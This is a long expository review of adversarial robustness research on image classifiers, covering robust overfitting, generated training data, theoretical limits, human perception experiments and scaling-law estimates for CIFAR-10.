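In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer direct evidence of what happens in the later epochs. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first network classified up to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly, and the second 0%. But a network classified the 5,000 easiest images well under attack even if it had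 never trained on them.

The 0% is partly due to selection, since Lee and colleagues picked the images that networks find hardest. But the contrast with 100% shows that the first network had memorised the labels of these images and had learned nothing that would have let it recognise them without training on them.

Memorising these images also seems to harm robustness. When Lee and colleagues left the 10,000 hardest images out of training, robust accuracy on test images rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

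With ordinary training, networks trained on only the hardest 10,000 images reached a clean accuracy of 77.60%, close to the 78.46% reached by those trained on only the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the easiest images gave a robust accuracy of 39.56%, while the hardest gave 8.68%, which is worse than guessing.

A smaller dataset can therefore produce a more robust network. Whether this contradicts the data-shortage explanation depends on why some images are hard, which the experiments of Lee and colleagues don't establish. An image may be hard because it shows an unusual kind of cat, in which case a few thousand more images of that kind might make it easy. Or it may be hard because the attack can turn it into an invalid image, in which case no amount of data would help.

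A low robust training error on a small dataset means little. Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 network classified all its training images correctly under attack, but it may have memorised many of them.

### How the gap closes

Wang and colleagues show how both parts of the error change as a dataset grows. In the runs below, they trained the smaller WideResNet for 400 epochs on batches of 30% original images and 70% images generated by EDM. The network therefore processed 14 million generated images, counting repeats, and each original 120 times, regardless of the size of the generated set. The accuracies are for test images under a 40-step PGD attack.

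| Generated images | Average number of times each appeared | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 points |
| 50,000 | 280 | 56.96% | 50.02% | 6.94 points |
| 100,000 | 140 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 points |
| 200,000 | 70 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 points |
| 500,000 | 28 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 points |
| 1 million | 14 | 64.67% | 64.50% | 0.17 points |
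| 10 million | 1.4 | 65.03% | 64.96% | 0.07 points |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 points |

Robust overfitting disappears with around 500,000 generated images. The best epoch was 86 of 400 in a run without generated images and 2,358 of 2,400 in a run with 20 million.

When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, the training loss approached zero, so the network classified nearly all its attacked training images correctly. They describe the final gap between training and test accuracy as nearly 60 points, but it can be at most about 53.5 because test accuracy was 46.47%. As they added generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set. Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on larger and larger subsets of CIFAR-10.

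Wang and colleagues plot the training accuracies without listing them, but we can estimate the one for the largest set. With 50 million generated images, the network rarely trains on the same one twice, so it has little chance to memorise any, and its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on new generated images. If its accuracy under attack is 5.74 points higher on generated images than on real ones, the difference Gowal and colleagues found for DDPM, then it correctly classifies about 71% of its generated training images under attack.

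| | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | near 0% | 53.5% |
| 50 million generated images | roughly 29% (estimate) | 34.8% |

The training error rose because the network could no longer memorise its training data. Over the same range, the test error fell by almost 19 points, so training errors don't mean that the extra data failed to help. But once the gap between training and test error has closed, more images of the same kind can't help this network much with this training schedule.

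### What no amount of data removes

Suppose a model trains on a stream of images that never repeat, and attacks target each image just before the model learns from it. The model can't have memorised the image, so it is as likely to fail on it as on any new image. There is therefore no gap between the training error and the true robust error.

This gives a precise meaning to "the part that data cannot fix". Let $R(f)$ be the true robust error of a classifier $f$. Let $f_n$ be the classifier that a given model and training method produce from $n$ images, and $f_\infty$ the one they approach with unlimited images. Then

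$$R(f_n)=\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_\infty)}_{\text{more data would remove}}+\underbrace{R(f_\infty)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The training error on a small dataset is a poor estimate of the remainder. Let $R_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest true robust error that any setting of the model's weights achieves. If training found the weights with the lowest possible robust training error, then on average

$$E_{\text{train}}\;\le\;R_{\text{best}}\;\le\;R(f_n).$$

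The right-hand inequality holds by definition. The left-hand one holds because the best weights average an error of $R_{\text{best}}$ over random training sets, and weights chosen to fit a particular set do at least as well on it. With 50,000 images, the bounds are near 0% and 53.5%, so they barely constrain $R_{\text{best}}$. With 50 million, they are about 29% and 35%, and most of that gap comes from the difference between generated and real images.

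Real training doesn't find the best weights, though, so even the narrow range reflects the particular training run more than the network. Longer training with larger batches brought the same network to 68.4% under the same attack, about three points above the best run in the table. The larger WideResNet and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues did even better with images from the same generator. The remainder depends on the model and the training method, and improvements in both have reduced it.

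### A network that cannot fit its data

The clearest case of remaining failure comes from networks with provable robustness. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added the EDM images of Wang and colleagues to the training data of several such networks. One of them, SortNet, is designed so that no class score can change by more than the largest change to a colour value. A correctly classified image counts towards certified accuracy if its top score leads the next by more than 2ε, because no attack within radius ε can then change the answer.

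| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.81% | 36.50% |
| 1 million | 54.72% | 41.76% |
| 5 million | 54.36% | 41.52% |
| 10 million | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The first million images added more than five points, and another nine million added 0.02. Unused images can't explain the smaller gain, because training used 35,000 generated images in each of 6,000 epochs, so even in the largest set each image appeared about 21 times.

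Altstidl and colleagues report that generated data removed most of the generalization gap, regardless of how much they used, but they measured the gap on unaltered images, not attacked ones. Still, if clean accuracy is about 55% on test images and not much higher on training images, the network misclassifies nearly half of its training images even without an attack. Its robust training error must be at least as large.

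Even without generated data, a version of SortNet trained for 3,000 epochs had a clean test accuracy of 56.09%, which was 12.89 points below its clean training accuracy, so it classified only about 69% of its unaltered training images correctly. The restriction that makes the guarantee possible also makes SortNet bad at fitting images, and more data won't change that. Its certified accuracy is weak evidence about other designs, since ordinary networks with adversarial training exceed 70% robust accuracy on the same test images.

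Altstidl and colleagues were able to train larger versions of another design, LOT, which gives guarantees against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. A larger network and longer training helped much more when generated data was added. Going from a small network trained for 200 epochs to a large one trained for 600 raised certified accuracy by 3.1 points with five million generated images and by 0.9 points without them.

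### Is the network too small?

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that small networks learned nothing meaningful when trained against PGD, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. Larger networks fitted the attacked images increasingly well. On MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that robustness on ImageNet kept improving with depth up to a 638-layer ResNet. Ordinary accuracy improves little beyond the 152 layers of a standard deep ResNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that attacked images need a larger network to fit because they form a more complex distribution than clean ones.

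Most ImageNet studies report robust accuracy only on test images, so the evidence about training errors there is indirect. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found suggests that a ResNet-50 can still memorise some of ImageNet's 1.2 million images under attack. The ViT-H transformer trained with AdvXL, however, processed 5.12 billion images during the main stage of training, or about four for each picture in DataComp-1B. On CIFAR-10, even 28 appearances per generated image caused almost no overfitting. ViT-H therefore probably resists attacks on its training pictures little better than attacks on new ones, and much of its 31.8% robust error on ImageNet's test images is probably error that would also occur on training images. This is only a rough inference, because the model learned to match images with captions, and web pictures differ from ImageNet's.

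Wang and colleagues also say network size is why their curve flattens after 500,000 generated images. Size is part of the reason, since the larger WideResNet gained more. But longer training also improved the smaller network, so it hadn't reached its capacity after 400 epochs.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why robust models may have to be large. The theorem concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A small constant means that small changes to an image can't have a large effect. Suppose there are $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ in $d$ dimensions and the model has $p$ parameters. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

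$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, meaning the part of the labels that the inputs don't determine, and $\tau$ is how far below that noise the training error lies. The theorem has three conditions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters aren't extremely large.
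- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens with Gaussian data in high dimensions.
- The label noise is greater than zero.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can match $n$ noisy labels only by chance, with a probability of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit the labels. A smooth fit, with $L$ around 1, therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas $n$ are typically enough if the fit needn't be smooth.

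For CIFAR-10, $nd$ depends on the number of training images and on which dimension one counts:

| Training images | $n\times d$ with $d=3{,}072$ | $n\times d$ with an effective dimension of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 500 million | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

With 50,000 images and $d=3{,}072$, $nd$ is about 154 million. The larger WideResNet has more parameters than that (267 million), and the smaller one has about a quarter of that number (36 million). With 500 million images, $nd$ is more than 5,700 times the larger network's parameter count.

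The theorem concerns models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise allows, which amounts to memorising them, so these figures don't mean that robust classification of CIFAR-10 images requires over a trillion parameters. A model that learns the real pattern doesn't need to memorise labels, and with 500 million images it would gain little by doing so. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has a clean error of 0.5%, so the noise is probably small. The networks trained on generated data get 7 to 9% of unaltered test images wrong, and with the gap between training and test error closed, their training error should be similar, which is far too high for the theorem to apply.

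The number of pixels probably overstates the dimension as well, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The last column uses an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which Bubeck and Sellke cite but warn may not suit their theorem. In a passage they call highly speculative, they instead assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and predict that robust ImageNet models need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. With a dimension of 40, the same calculation gives fewer than $10^9$, which the billion-parameter AdvXL model already exceeds.

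They compare the theorem with real networks on MNIST, where $nd$ is between $10^6$ and $10^7$ for effective dimensions of 15 to 150. The networks in the 2017 experiments became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. These figures roughly agree, but the theorem covers regression and straight-line distances, while the experiments used classification and ℓ∞ distances.

Without isoperimetry, a smooth fit may require far fewer parameters, on the order of $n$, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The paper also proves that the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$, and concludes that very large datasets hurt robust fitting. But for images with 3,072 values, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.007 for 500 million, so the effect is negligible unless the effective dimension is very small.

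### From fitting to generalising

The law of robustness relates a model's size to its smoothness and training error, but not to its robust error on new examples. Bubeck and Sellke called that connection a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, supply part of it for squared loss. Let $\hat R$ be the training loss on unaltered examples, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and ε the radius, now a straight-line distance. The average loss under attack is larger on new examples than on the training set by at least

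$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

On new examples, no function can have an average loss below the noise $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. On the training set, an attack can move the output by at most $L\varepsilon$, so a function that fits the set perfectly has a loss there of at most $(L\varepsilon)^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.04 on new examples. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training set than it is on new examples.

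More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Across all smooth functions, the bound still grows as $n^{1/d}$. Among functions with a low loss under attack, which training is more likely to find, the bound also depends on the radius. The bounds don't directly involve the number of parameters, and More and colleagues didn't test them on networks, so this work doesn't establish whether existing networks are too small.

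Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove a stronger result about the size of ReLU networks that separate two well-separated classes. A network of moderate size can classify every training example correctly under attack. For some distributions, however, low robust error on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

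For such a distribution, more examples would close the gap between training and test error on a small dataset mainly by raising the training error, because no network of realistic size can represent the robust solution. The gap is therefore misleading as a sign of too little data. If the data have only $k$ underlying dimensions, the required network size is exponential in $k$ instead of in the number of pixels. This makes it far smaller, but it can still be huge.

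The theorem covers the worst distribution that meets its conditions, and nobody has shown that photographs are as bad as this worst case. The benefit of larger networks fits the theorem, but it fits less extreme explanations equally well. On CIFAR-10, the larger WideResNet helped less than new generators and longer training did.

### A robust classifier that nobody can find

A network may be large enough and the data sufficient, yet finding the right weights could take too much computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, proved that this can happen. They first showed that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify one, provided the learner has unlimited time to search through the candidates. They then constructed a task with these properties:

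1. A simple linear classifier solves the ordinary version, and an efficient algorithm finds it.
2. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples determines it.
3. No efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find a robust classifier, even for small perturbations.

These are statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as the average gradient over many examples. They therefore include idealised versions of most neural network training methods.

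A simpler task shows how this is possible. Each example has 3,072 coordinates that are +1 or −1 at random, and its label is the product of the coordinates in some secret subset, except that 5% of the labels are flipped. As in Prach and Lampert's construction, one extra coordinate gives the label after any flip but is so small that an attacker can erase it. A robust learner therefore has to find the subset, which would make it right 95% of the time. There are $2^{3072}$ possible subsets, and about 5,000 examples contain enough information to identify the right one. But no known method can find it in a realistic time, and cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that problems of this kind are hard. Gradient-based training gets almost no guidance, because a nearly correct subset predicts the labels no better than a random guess.

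If photographs were like this, the robust generalization gap would again look like a shortage of data, but collecting more photographs wouldn't solve the problem.

The gains from generated images show that adversarial training on the original photographs alone makes poor use of them. Practical algorithms produced those gains, so computational infeasibility can't explain the errors they removed. It might explain some of the remaining errors, but nobody has shown that robust classification of photographs is computationally infeasible.

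## Whether people are robust, and from how much data

One objection to the data-shortage explanation is that people seem to resist adversarial attacks despite learning from far fewer examples than networks do. Someone who looks at an attacked photograph of a cat still sees a cat, perhaps with some noise on it, and nobody needs 300 million pictures to learn what cats look like. On this view, the available data must be sufficient for a good enough learner, and the fault lies with the networks and their training.

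Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit on the number of examples applies to every learner, so they can't treat people as a special case. If people become robust from few examples, either photographs don't resemble the Gaussian model or people start out with knowledge that the model's learner lacks. But it is uncertain how robust people are and how few examples they need.

### Attacks on standard networks barely affect people

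People cope well with disturbances that are not tailored to them, though tailored attacks are a harder test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people named pictures covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. Their accuracy stayed above 93% even with the most opaque masks, while several networks often did much worse with the faintest ones.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such attacks also fool people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The perturbation radius was 32/255, eight times the usual radius for ImageNet. They then showed the images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat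 and dog. As a control, they added the same perturbations flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the control images. In another test, people had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture that showed neither, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same design, with the same numbers of participants. The attack raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 points over the control.

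The effect generally disappeared when people could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be robust because their brains have feedback connections, which take time to act and which the attacked networks lack. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can derive from networks without such connections.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that much smaller changes also influence people, even when they have unlimited time. They showed about 390 people two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and asked which looked more like one of those classes (for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat). At a radius of 2/255, people chose the version altered towards that class on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images chose it on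 85.3%. The bias in people grew with the radius, up to the largest tested, 16/255.

This task measures whether an attack influences people's choices, not how often it makes them misidentify an image. The photograph's real content can't help them choose, so even a very faint signal can affect their choice. When people only had to name what an attacked image showed, they made few mistakes even at 16/255, so they did well by the standard of robust accuracy.

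Researchers disagree about how much people see in these perturbations. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often predict the label a machine will give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute most of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement dropped to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

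### Attacks on robust networks work much better

Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than attacks on standard networks do. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports attacks on one standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones. The resulting images were shown for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people, who chose among nine kinds of animal. When the attack targeted the standard network, people hardly ever changed their answer. When it targeted an adversarially trained network and the change to the image had a Euclidean length of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. Attacks that aimed at a particular wrong animal got people to name it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

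The effect was about the same at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so short viewing doesn't explain it. People were still more robust than the robust networks. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as a second network of the same type, which the attack had not targeted either.

A length of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, and random noise of that length doesn't stop people from recognising objects. But it is about five times the maximum length of 6.1 that the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 allows. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that with a length above about 20, an attacker can paste in an object of another class, in which case a person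 who reports the new object is correct.

Gaziv and colleagues count every departure from the original label as a disruption, so their result could mean either that the attack fooled people or that it changed what the picture shows. These are hard to distinguish because the usual way to find out what a picture shows is to ask people. Elsayed and colleagues note that any study of whether people can be fooled when they have unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

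### Nobody can run a gradient attack on a person

All these experiments attack a network and then show people the resulting images. A gradient attack on a person would require the gradient of that person's error with respect to each colour value in the image, and nobody has a model of an individual brain from which to compute it.

A black-box attack isn't practical either. Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on one image. A person answering every two seconds would need almost three hours per image, and more than three years without a break to get through the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attack also relies on exact class scores from a model that never changes, while people tire, remember earlier pictures and give a slightly different answer each time. The experiments therefore give only a lower bound on human vulnerability, whereas the networks' robust accuracies come from attacks aimed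 directly at them.

Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Fit a network to predict how strongly each site responds to an image.
2. Run a gradient attack on this network to find the small change that should alter a site's response the most.
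3. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the real responses.
4. Retrain the network on the new recordings and repeat the next day, over six days in total.

Changes of length 1 altered the responses, although people could tell the changed images from the originals only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Relative to their normal variation, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Changes with an average length of 4 could make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. The sites are probably more sensitive than these results suggest, because the attack was still imperfect. Its effect at length 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

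Sensitive neurons don't necessarily make perception unreliable. Recognition draws on many neurons, and an attack that changes one neuron's response may have little effect on most of the others. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the population or at a later stage, or that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than previously assumed. They measured neural responses, not what the monkeys took the pictures to be, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

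It is easier to see in networks how much a direct attack matters. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

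Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The same four agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree. In a simulation, a network whose preferences matched the average person's would have reached at least 85.5% on the first kind of picture, so the design didn't force the low figures.

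Nobody has built pictures to divide one person from the rest, so it is fairest to compare people with networks that the search didn't target either. Seventeen such robust networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People therefore share something that robust networks lack, and the gap isn't due to people having escaped direct attack. But the pictures aren't small changes to photographs and have no correct label, so this comparison measures agreement among people, not robustness within a radius.

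### Attacked images that no longer show their class

If attacks on robust networks sometimes change an image so that people also see a different object, a network can be marked wrong for giving the same label people would. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, which led the ranking. Three people and GPT-4, a large language model that accepts images, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered versions.

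An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images (some 280) were deceptive, meaning that the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong label. The others were too ambiguous to recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole test set by assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. Of the remaining 2,629, the three people classified an average of about 1,675 correctly.

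| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The network's robust accuracy is 16.75 points below people's, 19.97 points below its own clean accuracy, and 26.29 points below a perfect score. Removing the invalid images raises both the network's and people's scores but barely changes the gap between them. Invalid images therefore help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why the network does worse than people. The human estimate is also close to the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted separately for networks.

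The study's three participants all belonged to the research team, and three people are too few to give a reliable average. The assumption about the other 7,371 images can only raise the estimate of human performance. If people misread 3% of those images, the estimate would fall to about 88%.

More importantly, the attack targeted the network. Bartoldson and colleagues say the figures don't represent how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. Such an attack might ruin images that this one left recognisable, so 90.46% may be well above a person's robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

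The 96.46% figure also partly reflects the definition, since an image counts as invalid largely because people failed on it. The attack also may not have caused every failure. People were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions, or roughly 89%, so they would have missed about one in nine of these small pictures anyway, and some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

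Even so, the deceptive images qualify Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier. That finding rests only on photographs in the dataset, but an attacker can also produce images that no camera took. Some photographs are within 8 levels of an image that most of the participants placed in another class. No classifier can agree with people on such an image and also be counted as robust on the original photograph.

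### What counts as an example?

The other half of the objection is that people learn from little data. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated how many images a person has seen by a given age, which depends mainly on what counts as a new image. From eye-movement studies, they put the rate for children aged four to six at 2.56 fixations (separate glances) per second. With twelve waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 79 million seconds by the age of five, which gives these totals:

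| A new image counts once every | Images seen by age five |
|---|---|
| Fixation | about 200 million |
| Second | about 79 million |
| Eight seconds | about 10 million |
| Minute | about 1.3 million |

Even the lowest total is 26 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set and about equal to ImageNet's. The highest is below the 300 million generated images used to train the best-ranked CIFAR-10 network, and far below the 5.12 billion that the largest AdvXL model processed in its main stage of training. So people learn from less data than the largest robust networks do, but from more than the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set.

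Labelled examples are much scarcer. If adults named one object for a child every ten waking minutes, the child would have heard about 130,000 names by the age of five, many of them for the same few objects. But Carmon and colleagues found that the extra examples needed for robustness hardly need human labels, so the amount of data that matters for this argument is closer to everything a child sees.

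The examples in the theorem are independent draws, and neither the glances nor the labels match that exactly. A minute spent looking at a cup yields around 150 fixations, all on the same cup. Huber and colleagues cite recordings from head-mounted cameras in which toddlers see very few objects of each kind, very often. But continuous sight also shows the same cup turning, receding and passing into shadow, which a learner can use to work out which changes leave an object the same. A set of unrelated photographs doesn't provide that information.

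Huber and colleagues tested whether robustness grows with experience by showing distorted pictures to nine adults and 146 children aged 4 to 15. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others were smeared and rippled. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants pointed to one of 16 classes.

Children aged four to six made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures, but mostly in certain classes. They recognised 36% of clocks, for example, and adults 97%. The children lost about as much accuracy to distortion as adults did, relative to each group's accuracy on undistorted pictures. They were also 15 to 30% more robust than two networks that had processed a similar number of images, by the two higher ways of counting what the children had seen. One network was about as robust as teenagers aged 13 to 15, but it had processed 7.2 billion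 images, more than nine times the teenagers' estimated 779 million fixations.

This is good evidence that people need less data than networks to cope with distortion, but nobody tested the children on adversarial images. Robustness to distortion doesn't imply robustness to attacks. The networks trained on the largest datasets matched or beat people on some of these distortions, yet standard training on huge datasets leaves networks vulnerable to gradient attacks. A five-year-old might be as robust to attacks as an adult, or much less so.

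### Knowledge from evolution

Defenders of the data-shortage explanation could reply that people don't start from nothing. Huber and colleagues point out that evolution shaped the assumptions people start learning with, and that animals had good reason to recognise food and predators in fog, rain and darkness. Since no animal lives long enough to see billions of images, selection would have favoured animals that could learn from few. The experiment couldn't separate inheritance from early learning, because its method didn't suit children under four.

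In the Gaussian model, we can state exactly how inherited information replaces training data. In the earlier example, a learner needed five examples to reach a robust error of about 0.5%. If it inherits an estimate of the class centre as good as the average of four examples, it needs to see only one itself. An observer would see it learn from a single example, but it reaches that error only because the inherited estimate supplies the equivalent of the other four.

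People can't inherit a stock of pictures, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, which amount to less than a gigabyte, and most of them have nothing to do with vision. The genome could specify how the visual system is wired and how it learns. In this respect, evolution is more like the design of convolutional networks and diffusion models than like a larger dataset.

It is also unclear whether evolution prepared people for adversarial attacks. Fog and darkness aren't the result of a search for the worst possible arrangement of small changes, so selection for seeing well in them may have produced the robustness that Huber and colleagues measured without removing other weaknesses.

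Huber and colleagues also consider explanations that don't rely on inheritance. People often touch and hear things as they see them, which may make each example more informative. They may also create further examples while they dream, by recombining what they remember, and these would serve the same purpose as generated images in adversarial training. But better data alone may not be enough. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that models would need millions of years of natural visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do.

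If we count evolution as data, treating every useful assumption built into a learner as examples that someone else collected, then no improvement in a network's design could be evidence against the data-shortage explanation. It is more informative to separate the images a learner trains on from the assumptions it starts with. The human case then shows that, with suitable assumptions, a few hundred million glances, most of them unlabelled, are enough to make a learner as robust as people are. This also counts against the idea that robust vision is computationally infeasible, at least for the changes people are known to withstand.

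Human performance on attacked images doesn't show that existing datasets are sufficient for robustness. The three people who labelled the attacked CIFAR-10 images had been looking at real cats, ships and lorries for most of their lives, rather than learning to see from the dataset's 50,000 photographs.

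## How much of the deficit more data could remove

On CIFAR-10, each tenfold increase in data adds less robust accuracy than the last, so the remaining gain depends on how the curve continues. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to that curve. The best network has a deficit of about 26 points. According to the published constants, unlimited generated images of today's quality would raise its robust accuracy by about 5.6 points under one formula and 1.7 under another, while unlimited new photographs would raise it by 10 to 12 points.

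### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They also varied the quality of the images. They got five grades of image from one diffusion model, EDM, by changing the number of denoising steps, since fewer steps produce worse images. Two newer generators, PFGM++ and DG (discriminator guidance), supplied one more grade each. The FID, which is lower for better images, ranged from 35.54 for EDM with five steps to 1.65 for DG.

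These runs trained the networks only on generated images, nearly all of which were used just once. The researchers then tested each network with a 40-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 test images. They recorded accuracy and the loss, which is the error on the unaltered image plus five times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output.

### A formula for the loss

The main formula extends one that other researchers had developed for language models. It predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID:

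$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}.$$

The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and it vanishes as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to the limited number of images. $E'$ is a floor that neither more parameters nor more images can lower, although better images can. (Here $\epsilon$ is an exponent, not the perturbation radius.)

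Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted five of the constants to the DG runs, then $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to runs with three grades of EDM images:

$$A=6.69,\;\alpha=0.24;\qquad B=9.89,\;\beta=0.23,\;\zeta=-0.28;\qquad E=0.48,\;\epsilon=0.16 .$$

The result also predicted the losses of runs on two kinds of images they had left out. To turn a loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the DG runs:

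$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L .$$

A reduction of 0.01 in the loss is therefore worth about 0.75 points of accuracy.

The formula has passed one practical test. It implied that the record holder of 2023, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

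### Dividing up the best network's error

The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues don't split its error by cause, but their constants are enough to do so:

1. The network-size term is $6.69/(3.66\times10^{8})^{0.24}=0.0589$.
2. For the image term, $B'=9.89\times2.65^{-0.28}=7.53$, and $7.53/(5\times10^{8})^{0.23}=0.0751$.
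3. The floor is $E'=0.48\times2.65^{0.16}=0.561$.
4. The three add up to a loss of 0.695, and the predicted accuracy is $1.2575-0.7496\times0.695=0.7365$, or 73.65%.

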